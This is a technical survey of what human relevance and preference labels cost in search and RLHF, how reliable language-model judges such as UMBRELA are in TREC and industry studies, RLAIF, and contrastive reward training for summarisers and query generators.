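Relevance labels are a more routine purchase than RLHF preferences, and search companies have bought them for years. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) compared Bing's sources of labels. Its 2023 figures are relative to a typical crowd worker, and it measured accuracy against the preferences of people who had made the searches themselves.

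| Labeller | Accuracy | Delay | Throughput | Cost per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | +24% | hours to days | 1/100 | 8 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | hours to days | 1/15 | 5 |
| Typical crowd workers | baseline | hours | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | minutes to hours | 10 | 1/20 |

If a typical crowd label cost 36 cents, a label from an employee would cost $2.86 and one from GPT-4 would cost 1.8 cents. The employees were mainly scientists and engineers who worked on search metrics, but their labels were slightly less accurate than GPT-4's and cost about 160 times as much.

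This is a company's account of its own private data, and Thomas and colleagues warn that the comparison depends on Bing's contracts and training. The model's price also covers only the labelling. Bing used about 2.5 million preference pairs from real searchers to choose and check the model, and people still relabel a sample of its output every week.

*Automated Query-Product Relevance Labeling using Large Language Models for E-commerce Search* (Sachdev, Wen et al., 2025) reports that an outside labelling service took two to three weeks to label 1,000 query-product pairs for Walmart. The labellers spent the first week learning the task. The paper converts this to about 30 minutes per pair, but that is calendar time, including nights and weekends, so it is a poor measure of the labour involved. The best model configuration labelled the same pairs in a little over three hours, and most of the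 openly available models finished in under five minutes.

*LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (Wang, Whitworth et al., 2025) describes a small model that labels 150,000 query-result pairs in half an hour on one GPU. Pinterest uses it to compare two versions of its search on live queries. The smallest change in relevance that an experiment could reliably detect fell from 1.3–1.5% with human labels to 0.25% or less with the model. Most of the improvement came from choosing queries systematically by topic and popularity, which takes more labels than Pinterest could afford to buy from people. A sample of 5,000 queries, with 25 results from each version, can need up to 250,000 labels. Buying that many at crowd rates would cost up to $90,000 per experiment, while the model produces them in 50 minutes.

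Pinterest's labelling model learned from about 2.6 million human labels, which would have cost over $900,000 at 36 cents each. The company still pays people to judge experiments that change the ranking model, because the labelling model's biases could distort the comparison.

### A budget for search

The crowd experiment used an average of 214 judgments per query at just under 36 cents each, so finding the best passages for one query cost about $77. Doing the same for all 503,000 MS MARCO training queries would cost $38.5 million. Collecting only one judgment for each of those queries would cost about $180,000 in total.

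One MS MARCO label takes more work than one comparison because the assessor looks through ten passages. At 9 to 15 seconds per passage and $15 an hour, labeling costs 38 to 63 cents per query, or roughly $190,000 to $310,000 for the whole training set before fees and discarded work. This is expensive, but developers can reuse the labels for years.

The same 36 cents puts a price on the other designs:

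| Design | Judgments | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test set of 500 queries, comparing all pairs in small pools | 4,210 | $1,500 |
| Test set of 50 queries, pruning larger pools | 10,697 | $3,800 |
| Reward model, one round of 1,000 groups of four | 16,000 | $5,700 |
| One judgment for each of 503,000 training queries | 503,000 | $180,000 |
| People scoring 31,000 summaries in groups of 32, one pass | 992,000 | $355,000 |
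| Reward model, one round of 1,000 groups of 32 | 1,024,000 | $367,000 |
| Best passages for each of 503,000 training queries | 108 million | $38.5 million |

The 1,024 comparisons for one group of 32 would cost $367. But a labeller could read all 32 documents once, then pick the document each summary describes, making only 32 decisions. Reading 12,000 words at 240 words a minute takes 50 minutes, and the decisions add 16 minutes at half a minute each. At $15 an hour, the 66 minutes cost $16.50 in pay, or about $38 with the crowd experiment's overheads. A thousand groups would cost about $38,000, roughly a tenth of the price in the table.

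These times are guesses, and labellers would have to reread the documents for each new round unless the same people came back soon. But even at three times the estimate, the cost would be well below that of a small vendor contract.

Dong and colleagues' word "prohibitive" clearly fits two designs. One is a thorough search for the best passage for every training query. The other is reinforcement learning in which people score every output, since a single pass costs about $355,000 and training may need many. The word does not fit test sets or reward models built on small groups, which cost thousands of dollars. Sparse training labels and reward models for large groups fall in between, too expensive for most academic labs but affordable for a company that runs a search engine. Lambert's prices would make the reward models more expensive. At $10 per judgment, a round with 1,000 groups of four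 would cost $160,000.

### Long answers and citations

Comparing two generated answers takes much longer than choosing between two short passages, the task on which the budget bases the price of every judgment. The best-documented example is in *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an OpenAI model that searched the web and answered questions with references. Labellers rated how trustworthy each answer's sources were and how well they supported each claim, then said which answer was more useful. Each comparison took about 10 minutes on average, so the project's 21,548 comparisons took about 3,600 hours. The project also collected 6,209 demonstrations of how to research and answer a question, which took about 15 minutes each.

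The paper gives no wage, but most of the 56 contractors had a university degree. At an assumed $30 an hour, each comparison would cost $5 and the full set about $108,000, which a large company could easily afford. The researchers saw no straightforward way to split the task into much simpler ones. They also did not ask labellers to check independently whether the answers were true, because that would have been difficult and subjective. Labellers therefore judged whether the sources supported an answer, but the sources could still be wrong.

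Checking citations is simpler, but the number of checks grows quickly. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), assessors checked answers from 45 submissions on 36 topics. Systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but the budget covered checking only the first, which still took about 11,000 judgments. Checking 20 citations for every sentence would have taken about 218,000 judgments, or $78,000 at 36 cents each. More money would solve most of this problem, though each judgment might cost more than 36 cents because assessors have to compare a sentence with a fairly long passage.

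Organisers turn to automation when reports are longer. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), assessors compared each sentence of a report with each fact that a good report should contain, but only for reports of up to 2,000 characters. Software scored the reports of up to 10,000 characters, using facts that people had selected.

The longest outputs come from deep-research systems, which read many sources and write a structured report. In *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026), three trained annotators each compared pairs of these reports on eight aspects of logic and gave an overall verdict, making 27 judgments per pair. *DRBench Pro* (2026) used ten PhD-level annotators to check reports against lists of required knowledge, and 12 reports alone produced 3,695 items to label. A model judge assessed 2,304 reports for 27 cents each. At one minute per item, having one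 person label each item in those reports would have taken almost 12,000 hours.

Queries are also getting longer, so each passage takes more thought to grade. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, used 105 queries of two or three sentences each. They found writing these by hand too cumbersome, so they generated them automatically from clusters of shorter queries. To grade a passage, an assessor had to count how many parts of the query it answered, and a query could have up to ten parts.

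### Experts, languages and delay

Raising the budget doesn't increase the number of experts. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, 20 clinicians worked a total of 919 hours over five months, an average of about two hours a week each. The total is less than half a year's full-time work for one person.

An expert who runs out of time can also be hard to replace. At TREC, the person who created a topic usually judges its documents, because that person knows best what the query means. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025) describes a search task on technical abstracts in which assessors judged topics they had created, with a limit of ten hours each. Some ran out of time, and seven topics went unjudged.

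Every additional language needs its own labellers, and models are a weaker substitute where human labels are scarce. Pinterest trained its labelling model mostly on English data. Wang and colleagues scored search results for many queries with both human and model labels, then compared how the two sets of scores ranked the queries. The rankings agreed less in France (Kendall's tau of 0.48) and Germany (0.47) than in the United States (0.65). The average errors were small in all three countries, so the model may still be good enough for comparing two versions of the search engine.

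Hiring more people speeds up labelling, but each of them still has to learn the task. A three-week wait is only a nuisance for a test set, but it is a more serious problem for on-policy preferences because the team may have retrained its model by then.

### Disagreement between assessors

Even well-paid, trained people often disagree about relevance. Thomas and colleagues collected results from earlier studies. Two groups of trained assessors who labelled the same TREC documents agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. When crowd workers relabelled TREC documents, their kappa with the original assessors was between 0.24 and 0.52, and workers in a supervised laboratory reached 0.58. In another study, assessors who saw a document a second time gave it the same label only 52% of the time.

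Agreement was far lower in one check of citations. An independent judge reassessed 537 pairs, each a sentence from the TREC 2024 answers and a passage it cited, and agreed with the original human judge at a kappa of 0.07. The check was meant to explain disagreements between the original judge and a model. If the pairs were drawn from those disagreements, agreement on ordinary citations would be higher.

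Clear rules can greatly raise agreement between annotators. For *KuaiSearch* (2026), a product-search dataset, three annotators with industry experience followed detailed guidelines and agreed on 93% of labels, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.89. The annotators for *DRBench Pro* reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 on whether a report contained a specific piece of knowledge. Both tasks were narrower than deciding which of two answers is more useful, a task on which the annotators for *WebGPT* agreed 73% of the time.

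Extra votes reduce random disagreement but raise the cost of labelling. If each labeller independently picks the better answer 84% of the time, two of them will agree 73% of the time, which matches the agreement rate in the WebGPT project. A majority of three would be right 93% of the time, but each comparison would then take half an hour of work instead of ten minutes. Developers who only want to rank search systems may not need the extra votes. In an experiment that Thomas and colleagues cite, replacing one set of assessors with another changed many labels, but the two resulting rankings of 33 runs were similar, with a Kendall's tau of 0.94.

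Having labellers vote doesn't help when they share the same misunderstanding. Thomas and colleagues give the example of people who type a query only to reach a particular website. Labellers who don't recognise this won't reward a search engine for returning that site, and buying more labels from them will only repeat the error.

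## Using a language model as the judge

A language model can make the same judgments for far less money. Bing reported that GPT-4 cost a twentieth as much as crowd workers. At that ratio, the 992,000 comparisons for one pass over a summariser's outputs would cost about $18,000 instead of $355,000. Whether the model's judgments can replace human ones depends on how closely they match what people would have decided, and on whether developers use them to compare systems or to train one.

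### The prompt and the grades

A model judge is usually a general-purpose language model with a prompt that describes the task. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *UMBRELA*, published an open-source version of Bing's method, and several later studies use its prompt. The prompt contains one query, one passage and the definitions of four grades:

- 0: the passage has nothing to do with the query.
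- 1: it seems related but doesn't answer the query.
- 2: it has some answer, but the answer is unclear or buried in other material.
- 3: it is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer.

The prompt then splits the problem into steps. The model has to consider what the searcher probably wanted, measure how well the passage matches that intent and how trustworthy the passage is, and combine the two measurements (called aspects) into a final grade. It returns only the grade.

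UMBRELA is a pointwise judge, so it needs 15 calls to the model for 15 passages. A pairwise judge needs 105, or 210 if it compares each pair in both orders. A listwise judge orders or labels the whole list in one call, as long as the list fits into the prompt.

Having the judge compare each pair of passages in both orders is worth the extra calls. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models pairs of passages with different human grades. Depending on the model and the test collection, the verdict changed with the order for 24 to 45% of pairs. When a model picked the same passage both times, its choice matched the human grades 85 to 93% of the time. So a developer can improve the labels a great deal by discarding verdicts that change with the order. The probability a model assigns to its own verdict is a much worse filter, because it was above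 0.95 in both orders for about three-quarters of the contradictory pairs.

### Turning judgments into training preferences

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is RLHF with a model judge in place of the human labellers. The method comes from *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harmfulness. They wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", had the model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to these principles, and fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each prompt, and a judge model chose the better one according to one of the principles. The researchers trained the reward model on about 183,000 of these choices and about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, so even the original version of RLAIF used a lot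 of human feedback.

A model judge can express a degree of preference. If it gives the replies "1" and "2" the log-probabilities $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, its preference for the first output is

$$p = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1}+e^{\ell_2}}$$

Developers can average this over both orders. Suppose the judge prefers summary A with probability 0.9 when A comes first, but only 0.4 when A comes second. The average is 0.65, which turns a verdict that depends on the order into a weak preference. The reward model then trains on the loss

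$$L = -p \log P(A \succ B) - (1-p)\log P(B \succ A)$$

where P is the Bradley-Terry probability. With p = 0.65, the loss is lowest when A's reward is 0.62 higher than B's. The rest of the training is the same as in RLHF.

For search, the main advantage of using a model as the judge is that on-policy feedback is quick to collect. When a summariser changes, the judge can compare the new outputs the same day, while an annotation vendor may need weeks.

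The best-known direct comparison of the two methods is *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) by Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google. They trained versions of the language model PaLM 2 on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful conversation and harmless conversation. For each task, they trained one model on human preferences (RLHF) and another on the preferences of a larger PaLM 2 model (RLAIF). Human raters preferred the RLAIF summaries to those of the starting model 71% of the time, and the RLHF summaries 73% of the time. For helpfulness, the figures were 63% and 64%. When raters compared RLAIF and RLHF outputs directly, they chose each about half the time. RLAIF did better on harmlessness, with 88% of its responses rated harmless against 76% for RLHF.

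Lee and colleagues also tried a variant in which the judge scored each output from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. This variant needs no reward model, so it avoids the problem of a reward model going out of date as the outputs change.

PaLM 2 is now several generations old, and a current model would probably be a better judge. A more important limitation for search is that each rater of the summaries read a single post and ranked several summaries of it. The results are good evidence that a model can replace people who judge summaries one document at a time, but they don't show whether it can replace people who check that summaries of similar documents differ.

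### How much the wording matters

How well a language model judges relevance depends heavily on its prompt. Thomas and colleagues measured this on TREC-Robust 2004, a collection in which expert assessors wrote the topics and also judged the documents. They had GPT-4 regrade 3,000 query-document pairs, 1,000 from each of three relevance grades, using 32 prompts that covered every combination of five optional parts. The table shows how much each part changed GPT-4's kappa with the assessors on average, with the two relevant grades merged.

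| Optional part of the prompt | Change in kappa |
|---|---|
| Scores for topicality and trustworthiness before the final grade | +0.21 |
| A narrative saying which documents count as relevant | +0.06 |
| A one-sentence description of the information need | +0.01 |
| A statement that the model is a search quality rater | −0.04 |
| A request to simulate five raters in one reply | −0.13 |

The worst prompt reached a kappa of 0.20 and the best 0.64. The two groups of trained assessors mentioned earlier agreed at 0.52. The same model could therefore look much worse than a trained assessor or slightly better, depending on the prompt. Thomas and colleagues suspect that the aspects helped because they made the model work in steps, and that other aspects might have worked equally well.

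They then took the best prompt and paraphrased its instructions in 42 ways without changing the design. Kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. One paraphrase that reached 0.72 had replaced the careful definitions of the grades with "no match", "some match" and "great match". A developer could not have predicted from the wording which versions would do well.

A published kappa is therefore a single sample from a wide range, and someone who slightly adapts a borrowed prompt could lose much of the agreement without noticing. A user can address this by collecting some human labels, testing several prompts against them and keeping the best. To check that this is safe, Thomas and colleagues randomly split their 3,000 pairs in half 1,000 times. Of the 32 prompts, the one that did best on one half beat the plainest prompt on the other half every time, and the best paraphrase beat the original wording 989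 times.

Testing prompts takes few labels. With 3,000 pairs, the margin of error on kappa was typically 0.02 or 0.03. With 300, it would be about three times as large. That would still be precise enough to reject a prompt with a kappa of 0.50 in favour of one with 0.72, but not to choose between 0.64 and 0.70. At the crowd price of 36 cents each, 3,000 labels cost about $1,100.

The choice of model matters too. In *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) ran the best of the 32 prompts on the same 3,000 pairs with 11 open models. Nine matched or beat GPT-4's 0.64, and the best reached 0.80. Some of this improvement may come from memorization, because the collection's labels have been public for two decades and could be in the models' training data. How well a model judges also depends on the collection. On TREC-Robust,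 the smaller Qwen3-30B had a kappa about 0.15 higher than gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but on two collections of web queries its kappa was about 0.07 lower.

### Rankings that agree and labels that don't

A test set only has to rank search systems correctly, and model judges' labels do this well even when many of them differ from human labels. Upadhyay and colleagues used GPT-4o with the UMBRELA prompt to regrade the passages from five years of TREC's Deep Learning Track. They compared its labels with the human assessors' labels, then ranked the submitted systems by nDCG@10 under each set.

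| Year | Kappa, four grades | Kappa, relevant or not | Kendall's tau between system rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 2020 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| 2021 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| 2022 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| 2023 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.91 |

Some of the disagreements were the assessors' fault. For the query "what is the daily life of thai people", an assessor gave the top grade to a passage about the Thai flag.

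GPT-4o might have seen these old labels during training, so a live evaluation is a better test. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues ran one at TREC 2024 and reported it in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024). They collected the queries from Bing's logs shortly before the deadline. Nineteen teams submitted 77 runs, each a set of ranked lists from one version of a system. Assessors judged the pools for 27 topics from scratch, and UMBRELA judged the same pools.

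The two rankings of the 77 runs by nDCG@20 had a Kendall's tau of 0.89, so about 160 of the 2,926 pairs of runs were in the opposite order. On single topics, the average tau was only 0.55, so the judge and the assessors disagreed about more than a fifth of the pairs.

The researchers also tested two ways of sharing the work between assessors and UMBRELA. In one, assessors judged only the passages that UMBRELA had not rejected, which shrank the pools by about 40%. In the other, they also saw UMBRELA's grades and could correct them. Neither method brought the rankings noticeably closer to the fully manual ones. However, each method had its own set of about 30 topics, so differences between topics could have hidden a modest benefit.

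TREC 2025 included a separate task for language-model judges, using that year's long, many-part queries. Upadhyay and colleagues report in their overview that five groups submitted 36 sets of labels, most of them on the assessors' five-grade scale. The best set, from gpt-oss-120b, matched the assessors' grade for only 34% of passages, and the other leading sets for 30 to 32%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reached 29%.

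These percentages are hard to interpret without kappa. The best set had a kappa of 0.21, while two others with 32% agreement had a kappa of almost zero. A judge could get that result by giving nearly every passage the same grade, if the assessors gave that grade to about a third of them. Some of the disagreement may also come from the instructions. The organisers' printed prompt includes a rule to lower the grade by one or two if the passage contains extra information, but this rule doesn't appear in their description of the assessors' scale.

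The models and the assessors ranked the systems similarly, even though their grades often differed. In the judging task, a combination of models had matched the assessors' grades only 27% of the time. The organisers used a similar combination of five models to score the 46 retrieval runs on the 22 queries that assessors had judged. The combination and the assessors placed the same two runs at the top and the same four at the bottom, in the same order.

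A simple model of the errors explains how this can happen. Suppose the judge's grade $m_i$ for passage i is the human grade $h_i$ plus a constant bias b and a random error $e_i$:

$$m_i = h_i + b + e_i$$

When a developer compares the average grades of two systems, the bias cancels because it raises both averages equally. The random errors shrink as the number of passages n grows. If they have a standard deviation of σ, the error in the difference between the two averages is

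$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

With σ at one whole grade, this is 1.4 grades when each system has one passage, but only 0.06 when each has 540 (20 passages for each of 27 topics). Real errors cancel less completely, since one misinterpretation of a topic will skew the grades of many of its passages in the same way. But in the TREC 2024 results, tau still rose with the number of topics. The rankings by nDCG@20 had an average tau of 0.77 with nine topics chosen at random, 0.81 with 18, and 0.89 with all 27.

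Averaging over topics doesn't remove errors that favour particular systems. A judge that overrates the passages that one kind of reranker ranks highly will overrate that reranker however many topics the test includes.

### Why single labels matter more in training

Judge errors do more harm in training, because the model learns from the individual labels. Random errors are still fairly harmless. If a judge reverses 20% of its preferences at random, a summary that should win 73% of comparisons wins 64%. The reward model then learns a reward difference of 0.57 between the two summaries instead of 1. The better summary still gets the higher reward, and more data makes the estimate more precise.

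Collecting more labels does not correct a judge's consistent errors. If a judge overrates passages that repeat the words of the query, a retriever trained on its labels learns to prefer such passages, and with more labels it learns this preference more reliably. The bias would largely cancel in a comparison of systems that all retrieved such passages equally often, but nothing cancels it in training.

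The TREC 2024 labels show how large the problem could be. Suppose a developer had trained a retriever using the passages that UMBRELA gave its top grade as positive examples. The assessors gave only about 30% of these passages the top grade and another 43% the second grade. They judged that the remaining 27% or so contained no part of an answer. Yet ranking 77 runs by UMBRELA's labels gave almost the same order as ranking them by the assessors' labels.

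A developer can reduce this risk by having the judge compare passages for the same query, because a tendency to grade high then matters less. But this only helps if the judge can tell the passages apart, and an over-generous judge often gives good and bad passages the same grade.

### Over-generous grading

Most recent studies find that model judges give higher grades than people do. In the TREC 2024 pools, assessors labeled an average of 172 passages per topic as irrelevant, while UMBRELA labeled 108. Upadhyay and colleagues attribute part of the difference to inferences that a person would not make. For a query on how to dispose of electronic devices, UMBRELA gave the top grade to a document about recycling batteries and light bulbs, but the assessor labeled it irrelevant.

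Not all of these inferences are bad. Another query was about what the Roman general Marius changed, and one document consisted of clues that described him without naming him. UMBRELA identified him and gave the document the top grade, while the assessor rejected it. A reader who already knew about Marius might have found it useful, but the searcher probably did not.

Smaller models seem to grade much more generously. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, graded 45 to 67% of passages too high and only 5 to 12% too low. They used versions of the UMBRELA prompt on the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning collections.

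Part of this imbalance arises because about 68% of the passages in the 2020 collection have a human grade of 0, which a judge can only get wrong by grading too high. A judge that picked one of the four grades at random for every passage would grade 62% too high and 13% too low. The figures are therefore stronger evidence that these models graded inaccurately than that they were especially lenient. With only two grades, the same models rated 19 to 45% of passages too high, so a developer with a small model should probably ask it only whether a passage is relevant.

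A model that judges more strictly than human assessors on one sample can be more lenient on a set with fewer relevant documents. Thomas and colleagues found that their best prompt made GPT-4 stricter than the assessors, since it labelled 44% of the documents irrelevant and the assessors only 33%. But they had chosen the sample so that two-thirds of its documents were relevant, whereas fewer than 6% are in the full set of judged documents. GPT-4 labelled about 10% of the sample's irrelevant documents as relevant. If it did the same across the full set, it would label about 14% of all documents relevant, more than twice as many as the assessors did. The assessors had rejected about two-thirds of those documents, and kappa would fall from 0.64 to about 0.4. Developers should therefore test a judge on the mix of documents it will actually grade.

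To find out why the grades were high, Yu and colleagues also added one sentence to the start of passages that both people and the models had graded irrelevant. When the sentence was the query itself, Gemma-3-4B gave most of these passages the top grade, while Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B were less affected. When the sentence answered the query without using any of its words, most of the models gave the passage a 1 or 2 and seldom a 3. So the small models relied too much on matching words, which BM25 can do with very little compute. A retriever trained on their labels could learn to do the same.

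### Written-out needs and shortened documents

One reason language models grade generously may be that a short query gives them too little information. TREC topics traditionally include a description of what the searcher wants and a narrative that defines which documents are relevant. Queries from a search log have neither. Keller and colleagues had language models write both for the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning queries, then had four open models judge the passages.

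On the 2019 collection, the models labeled 71% of passages at least "related" when given only the query, and 60% when also given the description and narrative. Human assessors labeled 44% that way. On the 2020 collection, the models' share fell from 63% to 51%, compared with 32% for the assessors. The four models also agreed with one another more often.

Describing the need behind each query did not always improve the judge's agreement with people. With only the original 2019 queries, gpt-oss-120b had a kappa of 0.41. Kappa fell to 0.37 when a model wrote the description from the query alone, but rose to 0.46 when that model was also given one passage that people had judged relevant and one that they had judged irrelevant. A description generated from a few words may state the wrong need, which the judge then applies consistently. The two human labels seem to prevent some of these errors.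 Two labels per query would cost about $36 for 50 test queries, but about $360,000 for a training set the size of MS MARCO.

On TREC-Robust, where people had written the topics, the human versions were clearly better than the model-written ones. On three grades, gpt-oss-120b reached a kappa of 0.56 with the human versions but only 0.44 with the best model-written versions. This suggests that it is still worth asking people who can describe what they are looking for.

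Developers might also save money by shortening the passages the judge reads. In *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments*, Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues (2025) replaced each passage with a summary of about 80 or 120 tokens. On three TREC collections, this changed GPT-4o's agreement with the assessors by less than 0.01 on a version of kappa that gives large disagreements more weight. GPT-4o also judged the summaries slightly more strictly, which brought its share of irrelevant labels closer to the assessors' share.

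Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was much less stable. On the 2020 collection, it labeled 54% of passages irrelevant when given the full text, 63% when given 120-token summaries, and 30% when given 80-token summaries.

The result for GPT-4o is encouraging, but the texts were already short. Passages in the newest of the three collections typically have 500 to 1,000 characters, or roughly 125 to 250 tokens, so an 80-token summary may be up to two-thirds as long as the passage. Summarizing a 50-page report would save far more, but the summary would also be far more likely to leave out the one paragraph that answers the query.

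### Specialist collections and other languages

Most of this evidence comes from English web pages, which resemble what the models read in training. *NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026) tested model judges on rules and regulations from Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts. Four of the court's auditors graded 812 query-document pairs on a three-grade scale. Three models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and the Brazilian model Sabiazinho-4) then graded the same pairs, each with two prompts.

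Kappa between the models and people ranged from 0.32 to 0.53. The auditors agreed with one another better, with kappas of up to 0.73. All six combinations of model and prompt judged a smaller share of documents irrelevant (26 to 52%) than any of the auditors did (57 to 67%). This is stronger evidence that the models overrate relevance than a count of errors would be, because it compares them with several people who also disagreed among themselves. Asking for a short justification before the grade made almost no difference.

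Specialist knowledge caused some of the disagreement between the auditors. The query "regimento interno" (rules of procedure) could refer to the rules of the court or to those of its training institute, and many later acts amend both. The auditors had no description of what the searcher wanted, so each had to decide which of these documents were relevant. A model has to make the same decision without the auditors' knowledge of the institution.

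The system rankings were again much better than the labels. When 15 search systems were scored by nDCG@10 or mean reciprocal rank, the models' rankings often had a tau above 0.90 with the ranking from the combined human labels. Some of the models' rankings were closer to the combined human ranking than a single auditor's was, even though the combination included each auditor's labels. The rankings were less reliable when the researchers scored systems by the share of the top ten documents that were relevant, or by the share of all relevant documents that appeared in the top ten. The sample of systems was also narrow, since eight of the 15 were versions of BM25.

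The Brazilian model graded more generously than DeepSeek-V3.2 but often ranked the systems better. Training in the local language therefore did not guarantee better labels. A developer who chose a judge by its labels alone might also have picked the wrong one for a test set.

### Distinctiveness

Even with a better prompt or a stronger model, a pointwise judge also can't assess distinctiveness, which depends on the other documents in the search results. UMBRELA's prompt contains one query and one passage, and a judge of summaries built the same way would read one document and its summary. In both cases, the grade would stay the same whatever other documents were in the results.

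With the three stories about Philippine share prices, such a judge could reward each summary for mentioning thin trading, a detail all three stories share. Training would then make the summaries longer without making it possible to tell them apart.

Developers can get around this by giving the judge more of the group. They can run a pointwise judge on every combination of summary and document, and reward a summary if it fits its own document better than the others. This takes G² calls, or 1,024 for a group of 32. At Bing's ratio of model to crowd prices, that would cost about $18 per group, compared with $367 for people to make every comparison separately. Developers can also put the whole group into a single prompt. At 512 tokens per document, 32 documents are about 16,000 tokens, which current models can easily process.

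Neither method has been checked against human judges as extensively as UMBRELA, because the large comparisons of model and human judges all concern single passages or pairs. The known weaknesses of model judges could also do more harm here. The documents in such a group are similar by design, so a lenient judge might give one summary a perfect grade for ten of them. A vague summary would then get the same grades as a distinctive one, and the summariser could not learn from the reward which is better.

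## Computing feedback from the documents themselves

A model judge needs 1,024 calls to check each of 32 summaries against each of 32 documents. Dong and colleagues replace the judge with a small encoder that measures how closely each summary resembles each document. In their method, reinforcement learning from contrastive feedback (RLCF), a summary receives a high reward if it is closer to its own document than to similar ones. This requires no human labels and no judgments from a large model.

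### How contrastive feedback works

Training starts from an unlabelled corpus and repeats five steps:

1. Pick a document at random and find the documents most similar to it. Contriever, an encoder with 110 million parameters that learned without relevance labels, turns each document into a vector. The inner product of two vectors measures their similarity.
2. Have the language model write an output for each document in the group, such as a summary or a query. It reads one document at a time.
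3. Turn each output into a vector with the same encoder, and rank the group's documents by their similarity to it.
4. Reward each output according to the rank of its own document.
5. Update the language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small.

For an output $o_i$ written for document $d_i$ in a group G, the reward is

$$\text{GRR}(o_i, G) = \frac{\lambda}{\sum_{j=1}^{|G|} \mathbb{I}\left(S(o_i,d_i) \le S(o_i,d_j)\right)}$$

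where S is the similarity, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The sum counts the documents that are at least as similar to the output as its own document is. That includes its own document, so the sum is simply the document's rank. Dong and colleagues call this reward the group-wise reciprocal rank and set the scale λ to 10.

Suppose we add a fourth story, which blames a typhoon, to the three about Philippine share prices. The table gives invented similarities for two possible summaries of the first story.

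| Summary of story 1 | Story 1 (New York) | Story 2 (interest rates) | Story 3 (peso) | Story 4 (typhoon) | Rank of story 1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Philippine stocks fall after New York losses" | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 1 | 10 |
| "Philippine stocks fall in thin trading" | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 4 | 2.5 |

A rank of 2 would give a reward of 5, and a rank of 3 would give 3.3. If the model wrote the same summary for all four stories, each story would have a different rank, and the average reward would be 5.2. In a group of 32, the average for identical summaries would be only 1.3. Large groups therefore penalise vague outputs much more heavily, and they cost far less here than with human labellers.

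The reward rises fastest near the top of the ranking. Moving from second place to first adds 5, while moving from 32nd to 31st adds 0.01. A summary that already ranks first gains nothing from becoming more specific. Ties lower the reward, so if the group contains two copies of the same story, the summary of either copy can receive at most 5.

As in RLHF, Dong and colleagues subtract a KL penalty for drifting away from the original model.

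The group affects only the reward. When the trained model later summarises a search result, its input is still a single document, so it cannot take into account that the other stories also mention thin trading. It can learn only general patterns, such as that stories about falling markets tend to differ in the cause they give.

### The time it saves

Computing the rewards for a group of 32 took 0.0022 seconds with Contriever, 11.3 seconds with a 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 as the judge for RLAIF, and 50.9 seconds with a 7-billion-parameter model. The encoder encodes each document and each output once, 64 texts in all, and the 1,024 inner products take almost no time, whereas a judge has to process every combination of document and output.

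At these speeds, scoring 31,000 summaries in groups of 32 would take the smaller judge about three hours and the encoder about two seconds. The same comparisons would take people around 8,000 hours, so either method removes nearly all of the human work. With either method, the model in training also has to write the summaries and learn from the rewards, so the 5,000-fold difference in feedback time is a weaker argument for contrastive feedback than it seems.

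### Results on search tasks

Dong and colleagues trained FLAN-T5 models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters on English text, and the 7-billion-parameter BELLE model on Chinese text. Each group had 32 documents. To save memory, they updated only some layers of the larger models, and only the last four layers of the 11-billion-parameter model. They compared contrastive feedback with RLAIF and with RLCD, which gets its preferences from outputs written under opposite instructions.

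In the main retrieval test, the researchers trained a dense retriever on synthetic queries from the 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5. They tested the retriever on 11 collections from BEIR, a benchmark that covers many subjects and kinds of search. The table gives the averages. Recall@100 is the share of relevant documents that appear in the top 100.

| Alignment of the query writer | nDCG@10 | Recall@100 |
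|---|---|---|
| None | 0.219 | 0.442 |
| RLAIF | 0.222 | 0.445 |
| RLCD | 0.215 | 0.434 |
| Contrastive feedback | 0.245 | 0.471 |

Contrastive feedback had the highest nDCG@10 on every collection. The largest relative gain was on ArguAna, a collection of arguments and counterarguments, where the score rose from 0.166 to 0.210. In a separate test on MS MARCO, contrastive feedback helped at all three model sizes. These results are the study's strongest evidence because the scores depend on existing relevance judgments rather than on how Contriever rates the queries.

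Although contrastive feedback clearly improved the training data, the resulting retriever still usually did worse than plain BM25. Dong and colleagues report BM25 scores for seven of the 11 collections. BM25 did better on five of these and averaged 0.351 across the seven, compared with 0.237 for the retriever.

The gains were smaller when the researchers added five generated queries to each document and searched with BM25. They split the seven collections at an average document length of 200.

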